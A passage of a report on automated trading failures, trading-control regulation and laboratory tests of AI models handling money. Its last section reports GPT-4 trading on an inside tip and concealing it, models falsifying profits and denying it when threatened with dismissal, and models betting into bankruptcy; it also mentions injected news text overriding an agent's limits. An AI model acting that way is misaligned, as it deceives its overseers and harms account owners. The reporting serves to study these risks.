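Knight's router malfunctioned, but a program that works as intended can also cause trouble if its instructions leave something out. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, in what is now called the flash crash. The staffs of the SEC and the futures regulator, the CFTC, investigated it together, and their report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), gives one large selling program a central role in the crash.

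At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall in the market. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index. The regulators did not name the seller, but FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* notes that it was widely reported to be Waddell & Reed Financial.

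The fund group set the program to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. Such a target normally keeps a large seller from overwhelming the market, because heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers. On 6 May, however, much of the volume came from high-frequency traders, who bought contracts and resold them within seconds. During one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200.

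The program couldn't distinguish this trading from real demand. If 100,000 contracts are traded in one minute, a 9 per cent target means selling 9,000 in the next. If traders then pass those contracts back and forth until the volume doubles, the target becomes 18,000, even though there are no new buyers who want to own them. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts into a falling market.

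The same fund group had made a sale of this size within the previous year. That time it combined manual trading with programs that took account of price, time and volume, and it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. This time the whole sale took about 20 minutes. A minimum price would have paused the program during the fall, and a minimum duration would have spread the sale over the afternoon.

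The futures exchange's software halted the decline. At 2:45:28 it automatically paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds, after which buyers returned and the price began to recover. The selling program continued until about 2:51, while the market was rising. Meanwhile the disruption had spread to individual shares, some of which traded for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 per cent away from their level before the fall, but an investor who had sold at half the earlier price did not qualify.

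The program had a design fault, but how much of the crash it caused is less certain. In the statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) argued that there was no single culprit. Bad economic news from Europe had unsettled markets all day, and buyers were already scarce when the sale began. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader whom the joint report had not mentioned, with placing large E-mini orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year.

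### Confirming a $444 billion order

A typing mistake at Citigroup's London broker reached the market on 2 May 2022, even though the broker had a working execution program and many more checks than Knight's router. Two British regulators fined the broker. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, which regulates market conduct, sets out the events minute by minute. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which is responsible for the soundness of large banks, adds the firm's earlier history.

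A trader wanted to hedge part of a client's deal by selling $58 million of European shares. The tool that could have worked out the basket of shares was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly into the order-entry system. The trader typed 58 million into the quantity box instead of the value box, which created an order for 58 million units of an index priced at about $7,684 a unit. The order covered 349 stocks and was worth $444 billion, more than 7,000 times the intended amount.

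Before continuing, the trader checked the size in a field that normally displayed the basket's value. But the data feed for that field was down, and the system had substituted a price of −1. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, which looked right for a sale of $58 million. Other fields on the screen showed the true value, but the trader did not look at them.

The system then showed 711 warnings in a single window, with only 18 visible without scrolling. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, 65 were hard blocks, which a trader could not override. The rest were soft blocks, which the trader could dismiss all at once with one click. One soft block was a $100 million limit on the total value of a basket, the check best suited to this mistake. Because of the missing data, its warning showed no amount, only a message that the value could not be found. The trader dismissed the soft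 blocks without scrolling down. A final window displayed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

The order then passed to an execution program designed to sell at around the day's volume-weighted average price. The program divided each order into small pieces and spread them over the rest of the day. The table shows the basket at each stage in Citigroup's systems, using the FCA's rounded figures.

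| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as the trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks at order entry | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the execution system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after selling had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Shares sold before the trader cancelled | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The hard blocks applied to each stock separately, at $2 billion or 200 million shares, so a large basket of smaller orders could pass. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the value of a whole basket since 2013, but the firm had never installed it in London. Although that block was set at $4 billion, about 69 times what the trader meant to sell, it would have cancelled the order because it applied to the basket's total value.

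Another control suspended sales of a stock when its price had moved too far. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5 to 15 per cent in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and had not reviewed it since. The control suspended only eight orders.

Once selling began, the slow schedule probably limited the damage most. In the 14 minutes before the trader cancelled, the execution program sold less than 1 per cent of the $189 billion it had received. If the program had sent each order to the market in full, nobody could have reacted in time.

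The staff responsible for catching such an error missed it. The team that usually monitored the execution system was on leave and had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the error. That desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and did not pass them on. It was busy answering clients' questions about the falling market, and phoned other trading desks to find out what had caused the fall. A second monitoring team, whose system filtered out most of the alerts, sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order and followed up four hours later when nobody replied.

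The trader discovered the mistake at 9:07 on a separate screen that showed the desk's risk. It should have shown a long position of about $1.1 billion in shares, but it showed a short position of $800 million that was growing quickly. The trader cancelled the order at 9:10:30, after several attempts. By then an index of European shares outside Britain had fallen by just over 4 per cent. Citigroup lost $48 million and received two fines totalling about £62 million.

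As at Knight, a smaller loss had come first. In May 2018 a client wanted to move a holding from another bank to Citigroup, which required Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because they were too large. Staff split the purchase and sent part of it again, but did not see that the sale had also failed until the auction was over. The purchase pushed up the closing price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, Citigroup received repeated warnings about its trading controls in the years that followed. The regulator also criticised Citigroup for testing its systems one at a time and never following an erroneous order through all of them.

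The Citigroup case is discouraging for an owner who plans to approve each of an agent's trades. Within a few minutes, a professional trader checked the order, dismissed the warnings and confirmed the total, and missed the mistake at every step. Approval works better if the screen shows one or two figures that are hard to misread, such as the order's value as a share of the account, and the software rejects the order when it can't calculate them.

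### When many accounts share a loss limit

A limit can also work as designed for one account but cause trouble when many accounts use it. In the 1980s many American pension funds and other large investors bought a service called portfolio insurance. It worked like the drawdown rules described earlier. The insured fund sold shares or share-index futures when share prices fell, and bought them back when prices rose.

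By October 1987 investors were managing between $60 billion and $90 billion of shares in this way, according to Stories.Finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, written by a former staff member of the official inquiry. That inquiry, the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), is better known as the Brady commission, after its chairman, Nicholas Brady.

The Brady commission traced the first fall in prices to a large trade deficit, which raised interest rates, and to a tax proposal that hurt the shares of takeover targets. Share prices fell about 10 per cent between Wednesday 14 October and Friday 16 October. Under a typical portfolio insurance formula, insurers had to sell more than 20 per cent of a portfolio after a fall of that size, or at least $12 billion of the $60 billion of insured shares. They had sold less than $4 billion by Friday evening, so they began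 Monday with a backlog of at least $8 billion.

Other investors understood this and sold first. Each further fall required the insured funds to sell more. On Monday three portfolio insurers sold almost $2 billion of shares, plus futures equivalent to another $2.8 billion, at whatever price they could get. The Dow Jones index of large American companies fell 22.6 per cent that day.

The formulas depended on a fund being able to sell quickly at close to the last price. This was a reasonable assumption for a single fund in a calm market, but it failed when many funds with the same rule tried to sell at once. The Brady commission called the apparent ease of trading beforehand an "illusion of liquidity". Only 3 per cent of American shares changed hands between 14 and 19 October, yet the value of all shares fell by about $1 trillion.

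No automatic halt interrupted the selling. The Federal Reserve helped restore confidence by offering money to the financial system. The commission recommended coordinated trading halts.

The CFTC (1988) doubted that this chain of selling caused the crash. Its staff thought the theory explained at most a brief misalignment between share and futures prices, which resulted from a wider change in what investors thought shares were worth. Share prices also fell steeply that month in countries where few investors used portfolio insurance, which supports the CFTC's doubts. The evidence that the insurers sold heavily without regard to price is stronger than the evidence that their selling explains most of the fall.

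The narrower finding is already a problem for the owner of a trading agent. A backtest of a stop-loss on one account treats the market price as given. If thousands of agents use the same model or default settings, their stops may sit at similar prices, and each owner will then get a worse price than the backtest predicted. Limiting position size gives more reliable protection than a stop-loss, as it does when the price jumps overnight.

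### Who set the stop-loss?

When an automated account loses money, its owner may blame whoever supplied the program. One of the first such disputes over an AI system was between Tyndaris, an investment manager in Monaco, and MMWWVWM Limited (VWM), the investment company of the Hong Kong businessman Samathur Li. Simmons & Simmons' *AI-powered investments* describes their 2017 agreement, under which Tyndaris would manage an account using signals from an AI system. VWM wanted no human intervention in the trading, to keep out emotion and bias.

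The system, called K1, read news and social media to judge investors' mood and predict movements in American share futures. A news report reposted by the Michael Dukakis Institute gives the sums involved. Li let K1 manage $2.5 billion with leverage of 10 times, using $250 million of Li's own cash and borrowing the rest from Citigroup. Trading began in late 2017, and by February 2018 the account was losing money regularly. On 14 February it lost over $20 million when a stop-loss closed a position. The loss was less than 1 per cent of the $2.5 billion but about 8 per cent of Li's cash.

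The S&P 500 recovered within hours. Financial Advisor's *Who to Take to Court When a Robot Loses Your Fortune* reports that Li's lawyers argued the stop-loss level was "crude and inappropriate". Li said Tyndaris had promised a system that would use deep learning to set a suitable level each day. Raffaele Costa, the head of Tyndaris, denied this and said people were supposed to set it. Daniel Mattes, whose company developed K1, said K1 was never designed to choose stop-losses and produced only signals about investors' mood.

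VWM claimed about $23 million from Tyndaris, alleging that it had exaggerated what K1 could do, and Tyndaris sued for about $3 million in unpaid fees. These accounts come from the two sides and from interviews, not from a court's findings. They do show that the phrase "no human intervention" described the arrangement poorly. An account can trade automatically on a machine's signals while a person chooses the leverage and the exit price. If the mandate had stated who would set the stop-loss and how, the central disagreement would have been much smaller. A better stop-loss might still have made little difference to an account with 10 times leverage that was already losing regularly.

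### Whose knowledge counts when programs make a contract?

Sometimes the two sides dispute a trade because their programs made it at an absurd price and the losing party wants it undone. Singapore's courts decided such a case between Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2, a firm that used a program to trade on it.

B2C2's program continuously offered to buy and sell ether for bitcoin on Quoine's exchange, basing its prices on the other orders there. If there were too few orders, it used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market price at the time. On 19 April 2017 Quoine's own trading program stopped posting orders after a change to its passwords, and the exchange had few other offers. Quoine's software also began automatically buying ether to close the positions of some customers who had borrowed it. B2C2's offer was the best available, so B2C2 sold about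 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin.

Each program followed its instructions, but nobody had set a maximum price for a forced purchase. Quoine's staff noticed the trades the next day and reversed them, and B2C2 sued. The Singapore International Commercial Court held in *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019) that Quoine had broken its contract, since its terms made completed trades irreversible. A majority of the Court of Appeal upheld that result, as Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports.

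Quoine relied on the doctrine of unilateral mistake, under which a court may set aside a contract if one party was fundamentally mistaken and the other knew it. It argued that its customers had believed they were trading near the market price. But no person at B2C2 was involved when the trades took place, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge to examine.

Both programs were deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so the majority treated the programmer's knowledge as B2C2's. It asked whether the programmer, up to the time of the trades, had known that only a mistaken party would ever accept the fallback price and had meant to profit from this. The programmer had chosen the price mainly to protect B2C2 when market information was missing, and the court found no such knowledge or intention. One judge, Lord Mance, dissented and would have asked what an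 honest and reasonable trader who saw the trades would have thought.

The test is hard to apply when the program learns from examples. SCL, a British society for technology law, points out that what a programmer knew before deploying such a system may explain little about a later decision, and that it may be impossible to reconstruct how the system reached it. With a language-model agent, it is also unclear who counts as the programmer. A company trained the model, someone else may have written its trading instructions, and the owner chose the limits. None of them may have thought about the price the agent eventually offered. The dissenting judge's test would be easier to use here because it depends on the trade itself.

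For now, an owner can't count on a court to reverse an agent's bad trade. B2C2 kept the benefit of trading at 250 times the market price, and an agent's mistake will usually give the other party a much less obvious advantage, which should be easier to defend.

### How common such failures are, and how far they apply to language models

These failures became public because they were large, disturbed a market or ended in a lawsuit. Knight's $7.5 million loss and Citigroup's $2.7 million loss appear in official documents only because investigators later examined something bigger. Formal penalties are also rare. The Citigroup fine was the Prudential Regulation Authority's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised it.

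Interviews suggest that smaller failures are common. In 2012, Chicago Fed researchers found that every exchange they interviewed, and two-thirds of the firms trading with their own money, had experienced at least one out-of-control algorithm. This finding does not give a failure rate, because it leaves out how many programs those firms ran and for how long. There is also no public count of the bad orders that controls stopped, so it is unclear how many disasters, if any, the basket limit at Citigroup's New York desk prevented in nine years.

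The comparison with language models is strongest for what happens after a program decides on an order. A limit that isn't connected, a missing price replaced by −1 or an alert that nobody reads would do the same harm whether the order came from a trader, a fixed program or a language model. These faults are in the operating layer, meaning the settings, checks and order handling around whatever makes the decision.

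The cases offer much less guidance on how often a language model will produce a bad order, which requires tests on the models themselves. Power Peg did the same thing every time the flag switched it on, so investigators could trace the fault to a change made seven years earlier. A language model may respond differently each time to the same account and news, and its provider may replace it without the owner changing anything. It might also catch errors that fixed code cannot, such as by flagging a $444 billion order on a desk that normally trades millions, or it might accept the figure −58,000,000 as the trader did.

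## Rules and inspections: the controls trading firms must have

Regulators in the United States and the European Union require trading firms to have working versions of the controls that failed or were missing at Knight Capital and Citigroup. Knight had a $2 million limit that could not block orders, and Citigroup's London broker had no block on the value of a whole basket. The American rule covers the broker that connects an order to an exchange, while the European rules also cover how a firm tests, changes and supervises the trading program. Both predate language models that can trade, but their checks apply to an order however it was generated. The American rule already applied to Knight when its controls failed in 2012, so a legal duty to have controls does not guarantee that they work.

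### An order on its way to an American exchange

An exchange accepts orders only from its members, so other traders need to use a broker's connection. Before 2010, some brokers let large customers send orders under the broker's name without going through the broker's systems. The SEC was particularly concerned about the quality of controls in such arrangements, according to a summary on the legal site JD Supra. It responded with Rule 15c3-5, usually called the market access rule, which is set out in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010). The rule requires the broker to check orders automatically before they reach the exchange.

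Suppose a small trading firm runs an agent that decides to buy 5,000 shares at up to $40 each, an order worth up to $200,000. The order goes to the firm's broker, whose software checks it against the firm's credit limit. If the limit is $10 million and the firm's earlier orders have used $9.9 million of it, the software must reject the new one. The limit has to apply to the firm's total orders across all exchanges, because otherwise the firm could place $10 million of orders on each. A broker that trades with its own money needs a similar limit tied to its capital.

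The software also checks for errors. It should reject an offer of $400 for the $40 share or an order for 5 million shares. It should also catch duplicates, since ten identical orders within a second probably come from a software fault. The right size limit depends on the share, because 5,000 shares may be a trivial amount in a large company but a whole day's trading in a small one. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* therefore recommends checks that take account of a share's average daily volume. It also recommends having a substitute price ready in case the usual one is missing, such as the previous day's close, whereas Citigroup's system used −1.

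Other checks concern whether the order is allowed at all. According to the SEC staff's answers to brokers' questions, a broker must block orders for securities that the customer may not trade, and let only authorised people use its trading systems. It must also make sure that its surveillance staff receive a report as soon as a trade takes place.

The broker must keep all these checks under its "direct and exclusive control", so a customer cannot raise its own credit limit. The one exception is that a broker may hand over specific regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker-dealer, by written contract and after due diligence, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. Each year, the broker must review its controls and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule, according to DFIN (2026), a compliance software company.

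### European rules for the program behind the order

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, requires a firm to test a trading program in an environment separate from its live systems before the program sends its first order. The tests must show that the program doesn't behave in unintended ways and still works when markets are under stress. The firm must also check that the program communicates correctly with the exchange's systems. A person chosen by senior management must then authorise its use.

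Before deployment, the firm limits how many assets the program may trade, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions, and how many exchanges it may use. A new agent might start with the shares of three companies on one exchange, with orders of at most €5,000 each. Whenever the firm makes a material change to the software, it must record what changed, when, who changed it and who approved it.

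What counts as a change is harder to define with a language model. ESMA's 2026 briefing suggests that firms consider retesting after they retrain a machine-learning component or replace an outside provider or data feed. It also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. A firm that rents its model from an AI company would presumably need to retest when the company replaces the model, but it can retest only if it knows about the replacement.

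When the agent sends an order, the firm's software must apply several checks. Price collars block orders too far from a set price range, and other limits cap an order's value and its number of shares. A message limit caps how many times the program may submit, change or cancel orders. An execution throttle counts how often a strategy has run and disables it after a set number of repetitions, until a designated member of staff switches it back on. With orders of at most €5,000 and a throttle set at 50 repetitions, an agent stuck in a loop could trade no more than €250,000 before it stopped.

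ESMA expects every firm that trades algorithmically to have hard blocks, like those Citigroup had for single stocks. To stop traders from evading a block by splitting an order, firms should apply value or volume limits to both the original order and the running total of the smaller ones. Limiting the running total also addresses the fault at Knight, where the router kept sending smaller orders after the original had been filled. ESMA also recommends soft blocks at a lower threshold. It wants traders to do something active to dismiss a warning, such as re-entering the order's details, whereas Citigroup's trader dismissed hundreds with a click.

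RTS 6 requires the trader in charge of the program, and risk staff who do not report to that trader, to monitor trading as it happens. Alerts about unexpected trading must appear within five seconds. At the average rate of Knight's failure, unwanted positions would have grown by about $12.5 million in that time, before anyone had read the alert, so alerts are a poor substitute for controls that block orders.

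The firm must also have a kill switch that covers every exchange it uses and can cancel some or all of its open orders. RTS 6 separately requires a plan for managing the positions that remain when the program is off.

Each year the firm assesses its own compliance and stress-tests its systems, which must cope with twice the highest number of messages from the previous six months. The risk department writes a report on the results, internal audit checks it if the firm has such a department, and senior management approves it.

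### When the exchange stops trading

If a faulty order passes the firm's and the broker's checks, the exchange may still stop trading. After the flash crash of 2010, American exchanges introduced "limit up-limit down" rules, which keep a share's price within a band around its average over the previous five minutes. The band is normally 5 per cent either side for most large companies' shares. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. Trading across the whole share market normally halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13 per cent. A 20 per cent fall ends trading for the day. European exchanges set their own thresholds for pausing trading.

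These halts respond to market prices, not to losses in any one account. An agent with $10,000 could lose all of it without moving the price of a large company's shares. A halt can even hurt an owner who wants to sell, because a stop-loss order cannot execute during the halt and the price may be lower when trading resumes. Cryptocurrency exchanges have no such common halt, so a pause on one does not stop trading on the others.

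### Why the checks sit outside the agent

At Knight, the part of the router that should have counted completed trades was broken, so the router could not detect the error. A separate check can still work when the trading program fails, provided it doesn't rely on the same faulty data. Such a check matters more with a language model, which may misread a limit in its instructions or follow a sentence in a news article that tells it to ignore the limit. Software that compares an order's value with a fixed number gives the same result whatever reasoning led the model to place the order.

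The power to change a limit also has to be separate from the power to trade. A trader who wants a larger position has the strongest motive to raise the limit, so ESMA expects the risk and compliance departments to take part in any change to a hard block. If an agent's login also lets it edit the account's limits, the check gives little protection, even if it runs in separate software.

ESMA also recommends building hard limits into the trading algorithm where possible. With a language model, these limits belong in the ordinary code that converts the model's answer into an order, because the model may not follow a prompt instruction such as "never spend more than $5,000".

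When firms set these limits, ESMA also asks them to consider the full range of signals their systems might act on, including signals from generative AI. The table shows what the checks could do about some plausible mistakes.

| Mistake by a language-model agent | Check most likely to stop it | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats one purchase hundreds of times a minute | Duplicate check, message limit or throttle | The orders before the limit takes effect, or a loop slow enough to resemble normal trading |
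| Orders 500,000 shares instead of 5,000 | Limit on order size or value | A smaller error, if the limit is far above the usual order |
| Offers $400 for a $40 share | Price collar | A price that is a few per cent too high |
| Keeps buying as the price falls | Position or credit limit | Every purchase up to the limit |
| Places and cancels orders in a way that resembles manipulation | Market-abuse surveillance, often by the next trading day | The trades it has already made |
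| Buys a permitted share after misreading an old earnings report | None | The whole trade |

The required checks don't catch an order based on a misreading, because it looks the same as one based on a good forecast. Both are for a permitted share, at a reasonable price and size. If the agent buys 5,000 shares at $40 and the price falls 10 per cent, the firm loses $20,000 even though every required check worked.

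The broker's credit limit does not cap such losses either. It protects the broker from a customer who cannot pay. A customer with $10 million in cash and a $10 million credit limit could lose most of that money through a long series of permitted trades. RTS 6 comes closer to a loss limit by requiring firms to set market and credit risk limits that reflect their capital and risk tolerance, but each firm chooses its own figures. Testing may reveal that an agent often misreads dates, but RTS 6 does not require a strategy to make money.

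### What inspectors found

Britain kept RTS 6 after leaving the EU. The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) by the FCA, the British regulator, covered ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls. Many ran these checks on an internal server, so an order that breached a limit could not leave the firm. Firms also introduced new programs cautiously, and some used small pilot trades that staff examined closely.

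The weaknesses were mostly in the work surrounding those controls. Some firms tested their programs against too narrow a range of market conditions. In some cases, firms had not clearly documented who was responsible for the pre-trade and post-trade controls, and some compliance staff poorly understood how those controls worked. Some firms had also fallen behind on surveillance for market abuse, or left a few staff to handle a large volume of alerts.

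One finding was that firms using another company's algorithms relied on that company to run the simulation tests, and that some did not fully understand how it had developed the algorithms. A firm that builds an agent on an outside language model would have the same problem, and probably a worse one, because AI companies rarely design general-purpose models for trading or test them as trading programs.

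The FCA based its conclusions on the firms' self-assessments, supporting documents, a data request and meetings. It did not report sending faulty orders through the systems to test the controls. According to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA thought matters had improved since a similar review in 2018 but still required attestations from two of the ten firms, which are formal assurances that a firm will make the necessary changes.

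The results elsewhere in Europe were similar. ESMA and national supervisors reviewed pre-trade controls in 2024, following the 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. Most firms had made the controls part of their trading and risk management, but their practices differed widely and were not always robust.

FINRA's inspectors have found more specific faults at American brokers. Some firms set limits that were unreasonably high for their business. If a firm's usual order is $50,000 and its cap is $50 million, an order 900 times the usual size will pass. Others raised a customer's credit limit during the day without proper approval, or had no adequate procedure for lowering it afterwards. Some left certain types of order out of their price checks, such as orders for the closing auction, much as Knight had left out orders for the opening auction. Firms also looked at each control separately and missed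 what a customer was doing across several connections.

FINRA described unreasonable credit limits and excessive reliance on vendors' tools in 2022 and again in 2024. It does not publish how many firms had each fault, so the findings don't show how common the faults are. They do suggest that an inspector, or an owner, should ask not only whether a limit exists but also what it is set to and which orders it covers.

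### Two Sigma and the unauthorised changes

Order checks also miss a problem that starts in the model. Two Sigma is a New York investment manager that uses computer models to decide what to buy and sell for its clients. In January 2025 the SEC settled a case against it over weaknesses that employees had identified by March 2019 but the firm did not address until August 2023. During that time an employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models, which affected the firm's investment decisions for clients. The SEC found that Two Sigma lacked adequate written policies to deal with the weaknesses and had failed to supervise the employee. The firm repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties. The settlement also covered a breach of the rules protecting whistleblowers.

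In September 2025 the SEC charged Jian Wu, a former model developer at Two Sigma, with fraud. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that Wu manipulated the firm's models to obtain millions of dollars in pay. Prosecutors also brought criminal charges. According to Foley & Lardner's *Parallel SEC Criminal Actions Have Not Gone Away* (2025), the indictment alleges that after the firm discovered the scheme, Wu made further changes to hide the earlier ones. The claims against Wu remain allegations. The settlement with Two Sigma concerned the firm's own failure to act on a known weakness.

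A price collar or size limit would probably not have helped, because altered models can produce orders of normal price and size. The relevant safeguards are a record of each change to a model and restrictions on who can make one. RTS 6 requires both, and makes firms list everyone with critical access to their systems, limit how many people have it and monitor what they do. For a language-model agent, the equivalent of a model's settings includes the prompt, data sources and model version. Someone who can edit the prompt without approval can change every later trade, and so can the agent itself if it has permission to rewrite its own instructions.

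### FINRA's advice on AI agents

FINRA's 2026 oversight report, published on 9 December 2025, was the first edition to discuss the risks of AI agents, according to the law firm briefing *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (Debevoise, 2025). Besides the risk of exceeding the user's authority, FINRA warns that agents may act without a person's approval, or take so many steps that nobody can trace how they reached a result. They may also misuse sensitive data or lack the specialist knowledge a task needs. A badly designed reward could lead an agent to make decisions that harm investors, as in the earlier example of a trading agent scored on its profits but not its full losses. Agents also share the familiar weaknesses of generative AI, such as presenting false information as fact.

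The suggested safeguards are mostly matters for firms to consider, such as how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, where to involve a person, and how to track and restrict the agent's actions. FINRA gives more concrete suggestions for generative AI in general: keeping logs of prompts and outputs, recording which version of a model was in use and when, and regularly checking the outputs for errors. Such logs would help an investigator explain a bad trade, but firms still need a hard limit to prevent another, and FINRA does not suggest how large an agent's orders or losses should be.

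FINRA followed this with Ruppert's note on 27 January 2026 (InvestmentNews, *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback*, 2026). FINRA's staff had spoken to numerous firms about agents, and the note describes six types that the industry was beginning to explore. One type executes trades, while others do tasks such as writing software and detecting fraud. Ruppert says that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees and may be less predictable than ordinary supervision assumes. The note creates no new requirements and does not give the number of firms using each type.

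FINRA's chief information officer, Steve Randich, similarly told a Bloomberg conference on AI in finance that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI", according to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*. He wanted firms to have people who are accountable for AI processes and look at their results, and he expected this to matter more as agents become more common.

The SEC is also relying on existing law. *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that examiners plan to check in the 2027 fiscal year whether firms' use of AI fits their legal duties and matches what they tell investors. They will also check whether algorithms give advice that suits the investor's profile or stated strategy. This check comes closer to judging the quality of a decision than the market access rule does, but it concerns what firms offer their clients. The EU's AI Act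 adds little for now because, as ESMA notes, it does not treat algorithmic trading as a high-risk use of AI.

### Do these duties reach a customer's own agent?

The duties apply to firms. Rule 15c3-5 covers brokers and dealers with access to an exchange or similar trading system. RTS 6 covers investment firms that trade by algorithm or let clients send orders to an exchange under the firm's trading code (direct electronic access). A private person who connects an agent to an ordinary brokerage account is in neither group, so these rules do not require that person to test the agent, begin with small trades or keep a record of changes to the prompt.

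A broker with market access must check any order for shares before it reaches an American exchange, whether a person or an agent wrote it. The broker's software should stop an agent from exceeding the customer's credit limit or sending the same order a thousand times. But it would let the agent lose most of the account through orders of a normal size and price. This requirement covers securities, which include shares, share options and bonds, so it generally wouldn't apply to an agent that trades bitcoin directly.

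European law goes further for clients with direct electronic access. The firm that provides the access must examine a client's systems before granting it, reassess them each year, and apply its own checks to every order, separately from the client's. If the client is not an investment firm, ESMA holds the provider solely responsible for the client's compliance. Most private customers trade through a broker's app, without this kind of access. ESMA's briefing also makes a firm responsible when it executes orders from an algorithm that "another market participant" operates. A broad reading could cover a private customer's agent, but the briefing does not mention such customers.

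According to Finder, Robinhood classifies the agents its customers connect as third-party tools and says it does not control, supervise or audit them. That may be compatible with the market access rule, which requires a broker to control orders but not the reasoning behind them. In a June 2026 letter to the SEC, members of Congress asked whether current rules can apply to such agents at all. For now, customers have to test their own agents and decide how much they can afford to lose.

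## Laboratory tests of AI models handling money

### GPT-4 and the inside tip

The order checks that brokers and trading firms run cannot reveal why an agent wants to make a trade. In an early and much-discussed laboratory test of a language model handling money, the reason was unlawful. Apollo Research, a British group that tests AI models for deception, ran the test in 2023 and had OpenAI's GPT-4 play an investment manager in a simulated company. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) recounts that the model was under pressure to perform when it received an inside tip, meaning information that is not public and is likely to move a share's price. GPT-4 traded on the tip, then reported the trade to a fictional manager without mentioning the tip, although nobody had instructed it to lie.

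The researchers also varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before it starts work. Some versions were permissive or stressed profit, and others strongly discouraged insider trading. The wording greatly affected how often GPT-4 used the tip. However, such soft instructions only make the offence more or less likely, and a hard limit against it is difficult to write. According to *Artificial Insider* (2026), the American ban on insider trading rests as much on court decisions as on statutes. Software can block trades in particular companies, but only if someone has already identified them.

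Shkolnikov argues that the test does not show a model forming a deceptive aim of its own, because the testers supplied the role, the goal and the temptation. GPT-4's answers also involved some random selection. If a program flipped one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it, it would make the trade and deny it a quarter of the time, without intending to mislead anyone. In Shkolnikov's own experiments on two families of models, some answers looked deceptive but had no deceptive mechanism behind them, while in others, what the recipient already knew did affect the model's preference for a misleading answer. The objection matters for predicting what a model will do elsewhere, but it matters less to the account's owner, who has an illegal trade and a misleading report either way.

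Models newer than GPT-4 have also given false reports under pressure. In *Survive at All Costs* (2026), researchers had four models act as a company's financial manager and calculate its annual result from data files. The system prompt warned that continued losses would lead to the model's dismissal. All four correctly reported the company's profits for 2020 and 2021, but each sometimes reported a false profit for 2022 to 2024, when the company lost money. When the researchers asked about the false reports, three models denied altering the data, even when shown evidence. The test involved no trading, and few owners explicitly threaten an agent with dismissal. Even so, the broker's statement is a safer source for an agent's results than the agent's own summary.

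### Letting a model choose its own stakes

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, tested whether models take more risk when they can choose how much to bet. Six models played a simulated slot machine, starting with $100. Each bet had a 30 per cent chance of paying back three times the stake, so the player lost an average of 10 per cent of each bet. The Kelly stake was therefore zero, and the best decision was to stop at once.

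Every bet was $10 in half the games, while in the rest the model could bet anything from $5 to $100. The researchers ran both versions 50 times with each of 32 combinations of extra instructions, for a total of 19,200 games across the six models. With fixed bets, the models went bankrupt in between 0 and 3.1 per cent of their games. Every model went bankrupt more often when it could choose its bets, in between 5 and 72 per cent of games.

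Part of that difference comes from the size of the bets. A player who bets $10 at a time must lose at least ten times to go bankrupt, while a player who bets $100 has a 70 per cent chance of losing everything on the first bet. Lee and colleagues therefore ran a further test on three of the models, with the same maximum bet in both versions. In one version the models had to bet the maximum every round, and in the other they could bet any amount up to it. The models that could choose still went bankrupt more often at every maximum from $10 to $70, by between 7 and 45 percentage points.

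The models that could choose their bet size could lose their money without making large bets. In a related comparison with maximum bets of $30 or more, GPT-4o-mini bet only $15 to $20 on average but played 17 to 20 rounds, and went bankrupt in 15 to 18 per cent of games. Eighteen bets of $17 lose about $31 on average, nearly a third of the starting balance, and a cap on each order would not have prevented this.

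The researchers then gave one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, its freedoms one at a time:

| How the stake was set | Games ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| $70 every round, set by the researchers | 2% |
| Chosen once by the model, up to $70, then kept | 5% |
| Chosen by the model every round, up to $70 | 85% |
| Chosen by the model every round, up to its whole balance | 80% |

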